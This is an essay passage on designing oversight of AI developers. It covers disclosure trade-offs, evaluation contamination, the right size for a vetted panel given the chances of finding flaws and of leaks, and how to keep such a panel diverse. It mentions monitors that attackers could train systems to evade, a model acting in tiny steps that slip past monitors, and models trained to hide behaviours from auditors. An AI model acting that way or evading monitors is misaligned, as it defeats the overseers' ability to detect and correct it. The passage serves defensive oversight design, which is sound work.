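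Those 50 fixes are good evidence that defenders can automate their search too, but not that openness helped, because Discourse's own team ran the scans and could have run them just as well on secret code. Discourse's better evidence for openness is that hundreds of outside developers have contributed security patches over 13 years. In Anderson's model, if AI makes attackers and defenders both ten times faster, the two gains cancel just as λ did. The delay between finding a flaw and fixing it everywhere remains, and it matters more as the search gets faster. Discourse can update every site it hosts within hours, but a developer that has to retrain a model will usually need longer, and secrecy about the flaw is worth more during that time.

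Secrecy also makes it easier to delay repairs. Anderson had long experience of vendors who kept quiet about flaws and fixed them only when publicity forced them to. He and his colleagues once gave a vendor nine months' notice before publishing a flaw, and the vendor spent all of it arguing about which department was to blame. A publication deadline puts pressure on vendors, but publishing a flaw can also help attackers. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, an empirical comparison of full and limited disclosure of software flaws, found that full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more targets. According to an LSE article on the findings, the attacks also ended sooner, probably because defenders put countermeasures in place faster. Neither policy was clearly better overall. If a weakness in a trained model has no good countermeasure yet, the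 harm from faster attacks would probably outweigh the benefit of full disclosure.

### Models that have read the test

Publishing the tests for an AI model can make them less useful. Developers train models on enormous amounts of public text, which may include the tests that evaluators plan to use, a problem researchers call contamination. A contaminated model can do well by reproducing answers from its training data, which makes its score a poor guide to how it will handle new questions. Ordinary software does not learn from its tests, so anyone can publish the tests for a calculator without making them less useful, provided its makers don't build it to pass only those tests.

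*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites other researchers' strong evidence of leaked test material in roughly half of the 31 models they examined. It also cites work showing that this contamination inflates scores more when there is more of it and when the model is larger. Keeping the questions off the internet doesn't fully solve the problem. An evaluator who tests a closed model through the developer's ordinary service has to send the developer the questions, and the developer might later train on them by accident even if a contract forbids it. An evaluator can test an open-weight model privately, so releasing the weights, whatever its other risks, makes it easier to keep a test secret.

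Evaluators can check for contamination by publishing only some of their questions. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a study of how safely AI systems handle medical consultations, released 30 per cent of its cases and held back the rest. The researchers built two systems to exploit the public cases, one by giving a model those cases and the experts' recommendations. Both systems scored almost perfectly on the public cases and clearly worse on the private ones. None of the models in the main study showed this sign of contamination, which the researchers could establish only because most of the cases were secret.

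Contamination can be accidental, but people also game tests on purpose. Hall and colleagues connect this with Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being good when people make it a target. They know of no good parallel in computer security for a system that becomes less useful simply because its full workings are public. They also acknowledge that if the measures are hidden, outsiders can't properly understand the system because they don't know what its developer is optimising for. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside auditors with access to confidential information should define their own measures and protect them against gaming.

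The difficulty extends to tests of whether a model behaves safely when it could do otherwise. Good behaviour is weaker evidence if the model's training data contained the test, because the model may recognise the test and behave differently elsewhere. Kerckhoffs's principle is still a helpful guide. Evaluators should design tests that remain informative even if the model has learned from every published account of how such tests work, as long as it has not seen the particular cases. They can then publish the method, the scoring and retired cases, and keep only the current cases secret.

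### What is a key and what is a design

The developer can now divide up pages 44 to 51, which it would otherwise show only to vetted overseers. Some of the details on those pages are small and easy to replace, and they protect the system only while they are secret. These include passwords, encryption keys, the current test cases, and the random choice of which of the model's sessions staff will review this week. The developer should keep these details secret and change them often. Most overseers don't need them to judge how well the system is protected.

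Other details are part of the design, such as the encryption method, how many people can reach the weights, what approvals they need, what kinds of work the monitors cover, and what staff must do after an alarm. A sound arrangement should remain secure even if all this is published, at least in outline. If the developer believes that a general description would let a thief in, it has found a weakness it needs to repair, and it should show the full description to vetted overseers in the meantime. Brundage and colleagues are right that many security details are legitimately confidential, but a developer should have to explain why a given detail must be kept secret.

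The exact rules a monitor uses to decide what to flag are harder to classify as a key or as part of the design. If the developer can rewrite them in a few days, they are much like a key. If the monitor is a trained model that takes months to replace, its rules are part of the design. Publishing them could still be dangerous, because attackers can often train an AI system to evade a detector, as Shevlane and Dafoe note. The developer should keep such rules from the public, have vetted specialists attack the monitor with full knowledge of them, and publish how often the attacks succeeded.

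Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a security system should stay secure even if its design is public, as long as its keys are secret. This is not an argument for publishing an AI model's weights, because the weights are what the design and keys protect. The weights need to be kept secret, as a key does, but the developer can't make a stolen copy useless by changing them.

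## How many overseers does it take to catch a mistake, and to leak a secret?

A developer that asks vetted specialists to attack its monitors has to decide how many to admit. Each extra specialist makes it more likely that someone finds a weakness, but also that someone leaks it. How much the developer loses by admitting only a few depends on the specialists' task. They may have to judge a question already in front of them, such as whether the evidence in the hypothetical 60-page report supports the conclusion on page 5, or find something nobody has noticed, such as a way past the monitors that page 55 does not mention. Small groups are much better at judging than at searching, but people who argue for many overseers often treat the two as the same task.

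### Voting on a question

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published what is now called the jury theorem. It concerns a group that chooses between two answers, one of them correct, by majority vote. The theorem assumes that every member has the same probability *p* of being right, that *p* is more than one half, and that members are right or wrong independently of one another. The probability that the majority is right then rises toward certainty as the group grows (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties).

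The probability that a majority of *n* judges is right is the sum of C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1−*p*)^(*n*−*k*) over every *k* greater than *n*/2, where *p* is the probability that each judge is right and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* judges out of *n*. If each judge is right 70 per cent of the time, a majority of three is right 78 per cent of the time, a majority of five 84 per cent, and a majority of 11 about 92 per cent. Going from one judge to 11 adds 22 percentage points, and any further judges can add at most eight more.

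A developer that replaced a thousand independent judges, each right 70 per cent of the time, with 11 equally accurate ones would lose very little accuracy. It might even gain some, because vetted judges can see evidence that the public can't. Matching those 11 would take about 200 independent judges who are each right 55 per cent of the time. If each judge is right less than half the time, a larger group does worse. For example, if a flattering summary misleads 11 judges so that each is right only 40 per cent of the time, their majority is right 25 per cent of the time. Once about a dozen judges are voting, what they can see matters more than how many there are.

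### Searching for a flaw

Now suppose the overseers are looking for a hidden flaw, and only one of them needs to find it. If each independently has a probability *q* of finding it, each misses it with probability 1−*q*, and all *n* miss it with probability (1−*q*)^*n*. The chance that at least one finds it is therefore 1−(1−*q*)^*n*.

If each searcher's chance of finding the flaw, *q*, is 1 per cent, a developer that cuts the number of searchers from a thousand to ten reduces the chance that anyone finds it from almost 100 per cent to 9.6 per cent. If deep access raised *q* to 20 per cent, ten searchers would find the flaw 89 per cent of the time, because each would be as effective as about 22 searchers without it. To match the thousand, each of the ten would need a 63 per cent chance. For a model that the developer has never released, however, the public's *q* may be close to zero, in which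 case even a few vetted searchers are clearly better than any number of outsiders.

Deeper access should help auditors find problems. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish three main kinds of access. With black-box access, auditors can only give a system inputs and look at the outputs. White-box access lets them examine and alter its internal workings, and outside-the-box access gives them documents, training data and the developer's own test results. Nobody can try every possible input to a large model, so black-box auditors have to guess which ones matter. White-box auditors can train the model further to bring out dormant abilities, and auditors who have read the developer's results can aim their tests at what the developer overlooked.

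Time also matters. In a January 2026 paper on external access, Charnock and colleagues found no leading company that appeared to have given outside evaluators more than 20 business days, the minimum in the code of practice they used as a benchmark. They also suggest that evaluators may need details of the safeguards and a list of known vulnerabilities to identify new ones accurately.

The size of the improvement is less certain. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) trained 56 language models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and to avoid confessing it. An AI investigator then examined each model 16 times with each set of tools, with ten guesses per attempt. It identified the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of attempts with ordinary chat alone and in 58 per cent with the best tool. By the search formula, one investigator with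 the best tool is equivalent to about two with chat alone, far fewer than 22.

White-box tools did worse overall than the best black-box ones, and a white-box tool that steered the model towards honesty cut the success rate to 22.3 per cent. Sheshadri and colleagues found that investigators sometimes used a tool too little, or could not tell useful evidence from noise. The best tools made the model continue raw text, write the user's next message, or begin its answer with chosen words, which people using an ordinary chatbot usually can't do, so the result doesn't quite show that public access is enough. It does suggest that developers should ask which kinds of access raise *q*, rather than assume that the most secret material is the most useful.

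Auditors sometimes need only shallow access to find a flaw. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) planted one flaw in each of 24 models that predict how stroke patients will fare. GPT-6 Astra audited each model three times, seeing only the model's predictions, and found the flaw in 69 of 72 attempts. But these models had only 25 inputs, many of them yes-or-no facts about a patient. A language model that can act over days on a company's network is much harder to explore from outside.

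### One alarm or a majority

Voting and searching also need different rules for turning individual beliefs into group action. If ten overseers each have a 20 per cent chance of finding a flaw, the chance that more than half of them find it is only 0.6 per cent. A committee that acted only on concerns that most members had noticed themselves would therefore lose nearly all the benefit of the search.

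But if the group acted on every report, it would act on many false ones. Astra's audits produced 1,089 problem reports that Liu and Yang could check with a program, and 60 per cent failed. Most of the failed reports described something that was in the model but too small to pass the test, but 15 per cent of all the checkable reports described things that were not in the model at all. More searchers would produce more reports of this kind, and somebody with access has to check them.

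The natural solution is for overseers to search separately and check together. One person's report should be enough to start a check, and the group can then vote on whether the flaw is real and how serious it is. A majority of about a dozen can do well at this stage, because everyone is considering the same question and checking a specific report is usually much easier than finding the flaw.

### When one person can publish alone

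A leak also needs only one person. If each of *n* people has a probability *l* of leaking a secret during the time it matters, the chance of at least one leak is 1−(1−*l*)^*n*, the same formula as for search. With *l* at 1 per cent, a group of ten has a 9.6 per cent chance of a leak, and a group of a thousand is almost certain to have one.

The people who leak may well have good intentions. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any member can act alone, such as by publishing a discovery, and each honestly tries to judge whether doing so would do good. Their estimates contain random errors, so a discovery that would do harm if published still gets published if just one member overestimates the benefits by enough. The outcome therefore depends on the most optimistic member, who is likely to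 be more optimistic in a larger group. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse.

In the main example, publication has a true value of −1, and the errors in people's estimates of that value follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. One person then has about a 16 per cent chance of wrongly judging publication to be good. The chance that at least one person does so is about 50 per cent with four people and 93 per cent with 15.

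The result depends heavily on how harmful publication is. If the true value of publishing is −3, with the same errors, the chance that at least one member of a group of 15 publishes is 2 per cent. Well-meaning overseers are therefore unlikely to publish the attack code on pages 21 to 35, and much more likely to publish something like page 55, where the case for secrecy is weak. A developer could probably prevent many leaks by not asking overseers to hide what is merely embarrassing.

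Majority voting greatly reduces the unilateralist's curse. In a group of five, with the true value at −1, voting and respecting the result cuts the chance of a harmful publication from 58 per cent to 3 per cent. When people can't consult one another, each can demand stronger evidence before acting alone, because the others may have had good reasons to hold back. The forum post *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* objects to the idea that the curse affects all agents, however well they reason. Bostrom and colleagues agree that ideally rational people could avoid it, but doubt that real people can do the necessary calculation.

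They recommend a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the curse. They acknowledge that this has a drawback. Most officials with access to the Pentagon Papers, the secret American study of the Vietnam War, would presumably have voted against Daniel Ellsberg's decision to leak them. One possible reply is that the vote should include outsiders affected by the decision. That is awkward when the decision is whether to let those outsiders see the evidence, which is one reason whistleblowing needs its own rules.

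The curse also applies to vetoes. If any one member can block an action, the most pessimistic member decides. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where each of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Fifteen overseers who could each block a model's release would block many safe models. It is better to let any one overseer call a short pause while the others check, and to require wider agreement for a lasting block.

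### How often people give secrets away

The best-known attempt to measure *l* came from research on conspiracy theories. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) wanted to show that hoaxes involving thousands of people would soon come to light. He estimated a leak rate from three real secrets that insiders had exposed, assuming that each had at least a 50 per cent chance of coming out by the time it did.

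Two of these secrets gave exposure rates of about four in a million per person per year. One was PRISM, an NSA internet surveillance programme, for which Grimes counted 30,000 people over six years. The other was the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left men with syphilis untreated, for which Grimes counted 6,700 people over 25 years. The third secret, faulty forensic work at the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), involved 500 people over six years and gave a rate of about 245 in a million. At the lowest rate, about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with a 5 per cent chance of exposure, compared with 42 people at the highest rate.

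The original paper's equation for groups that shrink over time was wrong. It implied that the total chance of exposure could fall as members died, which is impossible because a secret cannot become unexposed. A reader, nmrqip (2016), pointed this out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, posted on the journal's website three days after publication. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced the equation that March. The results for groups of constant size, including the three rates, did not change. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, complained that expert reviewers had missed an elementary mistake that outside readers saw almost immediately. The episode is a small example of the search argument, since a larger public quickly found what the few people who vetted the paper had missed.

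The rates are unreliable even with the corrected equation. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that Grimes sampled only secrets that came out, which makes the rates too high. Hagen also objects that Grimes counted whole workforces, most of whom probably knew nothing, which makes the rates too low. The three cases are also not much alike. The Tuskegee researchers, for example, published their work in scientific journals, so it was hardly a secret among doctors.

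The estimated leak rate depends heavily on how many people knew the secret. Robbins suggests that PRISM may have involved hundreds of people, or only tens. If 30 people knew, Grimes's method gives a rate of about 0.4 per cent per person per year, or 2 per cent over five years. That yearly rate is a thousand times the published figure. A 1 per cent chance of a leak per overseer is therefore reasonable as an example, but nobody has measured it. Vetted overseers also differ from the people in these cases, because finding and reporting problems is their job.

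### The best size for a group

It is now possible to weigh the benefit of another overseer against the cost. Suppose a flaw exists, each overseer has a 20 per cent chance of finding it, and each has a 1 per cent chance of leaking the secret:

| Overseers | Someone finds the flaw | Someone leaks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1% |
| 4 | 59% | 4% |
| 10 | 89% | 10% |
| 15 | 96% | 14% |
| 50 | Almost 100% | 39% |

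Let *c* be how many times worse a leak is than a missed flaw. The expected harm is (1−*q*)^*n* + *c* × [1−(1−*l*)^*n*]. Adding one more overseer to a group of *n* reduces the chance of missing the flaw by *q*(1−*q*)^*n* and raises the chance of a leak by *l*(1−*l*)^*n*. The developer should keep adding overseers as long as the reduction is more than *c* times the rise.

If a leak is as bad as a missed flaw, the best group has 15 members, though any group of 12 to 18 has an expected harm within one percentage point of the lowest. If a leak is ten times worse, the best group has four members, who miss the flaw 41 per cent of the time. If a leak is more than 20 times worse, expected harm in the model is lowest when nobody is admitted.

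These answers depend a great deal on the leak rate. The next table keeps *q* at 20 per cent and uses different estimates of the chance that one person leaks within five years:

| Basis for the estimate | Chance of a leak per person | Best group if a leak is as bad as a missed flaw | Best group if a leak is ten times worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grimes's lowest rate | 0.002% | 42 | 31 |
| Grimes's highest rate | 0.12% | 23 | 13 |
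| The round figure used above | 1% | 15 | 4 |
| PRISM, if only 30 people knew | 2% | 12 | 0 |

A developer that wants a very small group of overseers can therefore find a leak rate to justify it, and so can a critic who wants 40. Anyone who defends a particular number should state what leak rate they assume and how bad they think a leak would be.

Changing the probabilities is often more useful than arguing about the number of overseers. Many secrets about hacking ability need to be kept for only about six months, until open-weight models catch up. If the chance of a leak is 1 per cent over five years, it is about 0.1 per cent over six months, and when a leak is ten times worse, the best group size grows from four to 14. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box access", in which auditors can run any test on a model but cannot copy its weights, so they could still leak what they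 learned but not the model itself.

A developer can also divide the material among overseers. Hagen cites Fletcher Prouty, a liaison between the US military and the Central Intelligence Agency in the early 1960s, on how agencies split up their plans so that no single leak would reveal too much. Specialists who check the monitors on pages 44 to 51 don't need the attack code on pages 21 to 35. But overseers may then miss a flaw that is visible only to someone who reads both parts.

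The calculation also assumes that there is a flaw to find. If the chance of a flaw is only one in ten, the expected benefit of searching is ten times smaller, and the best group has four members even when a leak is no worse than a missed flaw. But nobody knows this chance in advance, and a developer that is sure its system has no flaws will always conclude that it needs few overseers. The model also doesn't count outsiders who work out the secret for themselves. In the late 1970s, when probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, the staff of an American magazine, the *Progressive*, pieced together the mechanism and published it.

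### Overseers who miss the same things

The most serious omission is that real overseers are not independent, even when they vote by secret ballot. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, people who never speak to one another can still make the same mistake because they have seen the same evidence or learned the same methods. If every judge relies on the developer's test results, and those results mislead everyone in one case out of ten, a majority of any size can be right at most 90 per cent of the time. *Jury Theorems* therefore rejects the idea that a huge group would be infallible, but still calls it plausible that larger groups are more reliable.

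Dependence between overseers harms a search even more. Suppose that each overseer has a 40 per cent chance of finding each one of half the flaws, and that the other half are invisible to everyone in the group. The average chance is still 20 per cent, but ten overseers will find a random flaw only 50 per cent of the time, compared with 89 per cent in the simple model, and adding more people of the same kind would hardly help.

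Liu and Yang's audits came close to this pattern. Their 95 per cent confidence interval for Astra's success rate was 80 to 99 per cent, after allowing for the three runs on each model not being independent. That is about as wide as one would expect from 24 independent runs, not 72, so the three failures were almost certainly all on the same model. Running the auditor three times found almost nothing that running it once would have missed. This matters because AI auditors make it cheap to run very many searchers, but a thousand runs of one AI model may be worth only a few independent overseers.

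A different method can add more than another attempt with the same one. In the AuditBench tests, the investigator did slightly worse overall when it could read summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditing tool, than when it could only chat. But it found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 attempts with the summaries and only 17 without them. It found a behaviour concerning animal welfare in 37 attempts with the summaries and 60 without. A developer who can use only two investigators would probably do better to give them different methods than to give both the method with the higher average.

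## Can a small vetted group keep the diversity that makes many overseers useful?

People, like AI auditors, help a group most when their mistakes differ from those of its existing members. Epistemic diversity means differences in knowledge, methods, assumptions and interests that make overseers err in different ways. Overseers who lack it make correlated errors, meaning that several of them tend to make the same mistakes. A developer that admits ten people instead of a thousand will probably get a less diverse group.

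### How many opinions a group is worth

Suppose someone averages *n* overseers' estimates of the chance that a model could evade its monitors. Each estimate's error has a mean of zero and a variance of σ², which measures its spread, and every pair of errors has a correlation of *r*. One can think of *r* as the share of the variance that comes from something all the overseers have in common, such as the same misleading test result.

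The average of their estimates then has a variance of σ² × (1 + (*n*−1)*r*)/*n*. An average of *m* independent estimates would have a variance of σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent estimates, *m* = *n*/(1 + (*n*−1)*r*), which never exceeds 1/*r* however large the group grows. The formula belongs to a line of work that goes back to Clemen and Winkler's *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985), which showed that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones.

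| Overseers | Worth if *r* = 0 | Worth if *r* = 0.1 | Worth if *r* = 0.3 | Worth if *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 30 | 30 | 7.7 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

Ten overseers whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 are worth more than a thousand whose errors have a correlation of 0.3. If the public's errors already have a correlation of 0.3, cutting a thousand people to ten only reduces the effective number of independent overseers from 3.3 to 2.7. The loss is serious when the cut also makes the group more alike. Going from a thousand people at 0.1 to ten at 0.3 reduces the effective number from 9.9 to 2.7, and adding more people of the same kind could never raise it above 3.3.

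The value of *r* for real overseers is hard to estimate. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) estimated that ten ordinary people answering questions about the meaning of sentences were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.08 to 0.16. Those people had no common employer or training, so the correlation in a vetted panel could easily be higher.

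The formula applies to estimates, and a search for flaws needs a slightly different one. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) starts from the chance that two overseers both make the same error, which is *p*₁*p*₂ + *r*√(*p*₁(1−*p*₁)*p*₂(1−*p*₂)), where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are their individual error rates and *r* is the correlation between their errors. Two searchers who each miss 80 per cent of flaws will both miss 64 per cent if their errors are independent and 69 per cent if the correlation is 0.3, so the second searcher still helps, but less than an independent one would. Neither formula accounts for a bias that everyone shares on every question, such as too much trust in the developer.

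### How vetting makes people alike

A developer can raise *r* without meaning to. Security screening tends to exclude people with foreign ties or unusual histories. Overseers who depend on the same few funders share reasons to avoid certain conclusions. A developer that chooses its own overseers will prefer people whose methods it understands and whose past criticism it could tolerate.

Similar training also reduces diversity, even among people who never meet. Engineers once hoped to make software more reliable by having separate teams write the same program and comparing the results. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts how John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this idea and found that the independently written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. Programmers with similar training had made similar mistakes in the same hard parts of the task.

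Many of the people who know how to evaluate advanced AI belong to one community. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) trace it to effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) and AI safety itself. They describe how the community develops and spreads its ideas through career advice and web forums, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. A summary of the same research from Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, adds that members work throughout the tech industry, academia and policy organisations. This is a problem for distributed oversight because a company's safety team, an outside evaluator and a government adviser may be formally independent but have learned what to worry about from the same forum.

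Ahmed and colleagues describe a culture but do not measure whether its members make the same mistakes. People who agree that AI could be catastrophic may still disagree about whether a given monitor works. The community has also invited criticism of itself. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interviewer asked people in the field what big mistakes the field had made. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the researchers who built their own institutions escaped academia's baggage but perhaps lost some of its strengths.

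Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, suggest a way to widen the pool of overseers. They argue that any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI counts as AI safety, and point out that the field often describes itself in ways that don't fit this view. By their definition, someone who studies biased hiring software is as much a safety researcher as someone who studies deception by advanced models. That person might well notice things that the usual evaluators miss.

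### Are the ten best people the best ten?

The best-known argument against a developer picking overseers for ability and treating diversity as a luxury comes from Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. They simulated agents searching for high points on a ring of 2,000 positions, each with a random height between 0 and 100. Each agent had an ordered list of three different step sizes between 1 and 12. An agent with the list 1, 4, 11 would check one step ahead, then four, then 11, move whenever it found a higher position, and stop when none of its steps helped. In a group, each agent started where the previous one had stopped, and they kept taking turns until none of them could find a higher position.

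Groups of ten agents chosen at random reached an average height of 94.53, compared with 92.56 for groups of the ten best individual agents. The best agents tended to use the same step sizes, so they got stuck in the same places.

Hong and Page also offered a theorem. In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson showed that it was false as stated, because it failed when two positions had the same height, and argued that the corrected version was trivial. Suppose there are six types of agent, none of which always succeeds alone, though all six together always do. A random group of 50 agents will almost certainly include all six types, while the best 50 out of 10,000 will all be copies of the best type, which by assumption do no better than one copy. The mixed group does better, but real overseers are not chosen from a pool full of identical candidates.

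Thompson also reproduced the simulation but denied that diversity explained the result. When she built groups to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure, they did worse than a typical random group. She concluded that the benefit came from randomness.

The theorem is easy to repair by ruling out ties. Kuehn (2017), in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, defended it, arguing that Thompson misunderstood how social scientists use mathematics, but thought her point about randomness valuable. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, found a better explanation in coverage, meaning how many different things a group's members would try between them. Hong and Page's measure counted the lists 1, 2, 3 and 3, 1, 2 as completely different, although they contain the same steps. Grim and colleagues built groups that covered as many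 different step sizes as possible, and these clearly beat the random groups.

Grim and colleagues also found that the result doesn't always hold. On a completely random ring, an agent that does well on one problem is just lucky and will do no better than others on the next. When the researchers gave neighbouring positions similar heights, some agents did well on one ring after another, as a real expert would, and groups of the best performers narrowly beat random groups. Random groups won again when the agents had a wider range of possible methods. A smaller group size favoured the best performers, which matters for a panel of ten.

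Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, went further and judged that these models give no reliable evidence of when diversity beats ability. Experiments offer some guidance. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*, a 2012 simulation study, cites earlier findings that diversity mattered more when groups estimated a quantity, and ability mattered more when they solved hard technical problems. Overseers have to do both, so a sensible rule is to require real competence from everyone, then choose among the competent for coverage rather than the highest scores.

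### Sharing bad news too early

A diverse group can lose its diversity when its members talk to each other. Zollman (2007), in *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, simulated scientists who repeatedly choose between an established treatment and a new one that, unknown to them, is slightly better. Each scientist uses whichever treatment currently seems better and learns from their own results and those of the colleagues they hear from. If everyone hears every result, a run of bad results can lead the whole community to drop the new treatment, and nobody then collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. If each scientist hears from only a few colleagues, bad results spread more slowly, and some scientists keep testing the new treatment long enough to find out that it works. The less connected community is more reliable but takes longer to agree.

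Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2017) reran the model with many more settings. Limiting communication made the scientists more reliable only when learning was hard because there were few scientists, small samples and two treatments of nearly equal quality. Otherwise, scientists who shared everything were about as reliable and learned faster. Rosenstock et al. advise against reducing communication as a general policy because people rarely know in advance which situation they are in.

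A panel looking for a subtle flaw may well be in the hard situation. Suppose an attack gets past the monitors one time in ten. An overseer who tries it 20 times has a 12 per cent chance of failing every time. If she tells her colleagues straight away and they all drop the idea, the panel will miss the flaw. If three overseers each try it 20 times before they compare notes, the chance that all 60 attempts fail is 0.2 per cent. The panel could get the same benefit without secrecy among its members by agreeing in advance that nobody abandons an attack until three people have tested it. This rule avoids Zollman's problem and is consistent with the objection to it.

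The protection should be temporary. In a 2010 paper quoted on Concept Cartography's *transient diversity* page, Zollman found that a community can preserve minority views by limiting what people hear or by including people with extreme opinions, but that doing both makes disagreement last too long. A panel with stubborn critics should therefore not separate them from the other members for months.

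### When each overseer sees one compartment

If the developer divides the hypothetical 60-page report among overseers to limit leaks, a specialist reading the attack code might notice that the model tends to work in many tiny steps, while a colleague reading the security pages might notice that the monitors ignore very small actions. Neither fact is alarming alone, but together they suggest that the model could act without the monitors noticing. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, in which the members of a group together have the evidence for the right answer, but each member's share suggests a different one.

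Group members may not share what only they know, even when they discuss a decision together. In 1985, Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to choose among three candidates for student president. When every student had read all the information, more than four in five groups chose the best candidate. When each student saw only some of that candidate's merits, though the group together had them all, fewer than a quarter of the groups chose that candidate. The students mostly discussed what they all already knew.

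Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 studies of this kind in 2012. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members had all the information. It made no difference whether they met in person or communicated by computer. Groups did better when they mentioned more of the information that only one member had.

These were mostly short experiments with students, and professional overseers with weeks to work would probably do better. But under strict compartmentalization, the overseers could not tell one another what they had read, as the students could. At least two people should therefore read nearly everything. The other members should each begin the discussion by reporting what only they have seen, in whatever general terms security permits.

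Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found in 2006 that groups solved hidden profiles, problems that require members to pool what each of them knows, more often when their members disagreed at the start, even if none of them favoured the right answer. Disagreement made them discuss the evidence longer and more thoroughly. This is a good reason to want real dissent on a panel, even if the dissenter turns out to be wrong.

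### Rival teams and real critics

The simplest way to preserve disagreement is to have everyone write down a judgement before the group meets. Ethan Bernstein, Jesse Shore and David Lazer tested a more elaborate version in 2018, with groups of three solving route-planning puzzles. People who never saw one another's answers found the best routes more often but did worse on average than people who always saw them. People who saw them only from time to time did well on both counts. This pattern doesn't hold for every task. Yahosseini and Moussaïd (2020), in *Comparing Groups of Independent Solvers and Transmission Chains*, found that whether people should work separately or build on one another's answers depends on their skill and on how complex the problem is. Still, an oversight panel can easily spare a week for separate work.

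Two rival teams can keep disagreement going for longer. In the most famous trial, in 1976, George H. W. Bush, then director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), let outside experts read the agency's secret evidence about Soviet nuclear forces and write a competing estimate. The trial addressed a real problem, since the CIA had underestimated Soviet missile building in the 1960s. But the organisers filled the main outside panel, called Team B and led by the historian Richard Pipes, with people already known to take a darker view of Soviet intentions.

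Team B reached more alarming conclusions, and several were wrong. It found no evidence that the Soviet Union had a new way to detect submarines, and suggested that the lack of evidence might mean the system was already in use. Its findings soon reached the newspapers. A Senate committee later complained that the team had represented only one segment of opinion. Team B widened the range of views considered, but its members all leaned the same way, so their agreement was weak evidence that they were right.

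A better design would recruit outsiders who disagree with the insiders in different directions. In simulations from *Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network* (Gomez and Lazer, 2019), groups did best over the long run when people with similar knowledge worked near one another, which preserved the different bodies of knowledge, and when people of different ability mixed. For a panel, this suggests one team of security engineers and another of machine-learning researchers, with strong and weaker members in each.

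A group that agrees too easily can also appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the majority, regardless of their own views. In 2001, Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers compared three versions of the devil's advocate with a person who really held the minority view. The sincere dissenter stimulated better thinking than all three. The other members presumably know that an appointed critic actually agrees with them. An appointed critic may still be better than none, but a panel can do better by giving the seat to someone who has publicly doubted the developer's safety claims.

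The group should probably have two seats for critics of the developer. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people often went along with a unanimous group that was plainly wrong about the length of a line. They went along much less often when even one other person gave the right answer. The Team B example suggests that the second critic should be somebody who doubts the developer for different reasons, or who thinks the other critic's fears are exaggerated.

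### Rotation, lots and published dissents

Panel members come to think alike as they work together, so it helps to replace some of them. In a 1991 simulation of learning in organisations, James March found that moderate turnover improved what an organisation knew. The newcomers knew less on average than the people they replaced, but their knowledge overlapped less with what the organisation already knew. But people who leave a secret panel still know its secrets. If a developer replaced all ten members of a panel every year, 50 people would know its secrets within five years, which could make a leak four or five times as likely. Replacing two or three members a year is a reasonable compromise, and new members need not see old secrets that no longer matter.

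Choosing members by lot stops the developer from picking its friends, but it does not guarantee diversity, because a panel drawn from a pool of similar people will also be similar. Groups that Grim and colleagues designed for coverage did better than random ones, which also counts against a simple lottery. A lottery works well when combined with design for coverage. Someone other than the developer can decide which kinds of expertise the panel needs and then draw one name for each from a list of qualified people.

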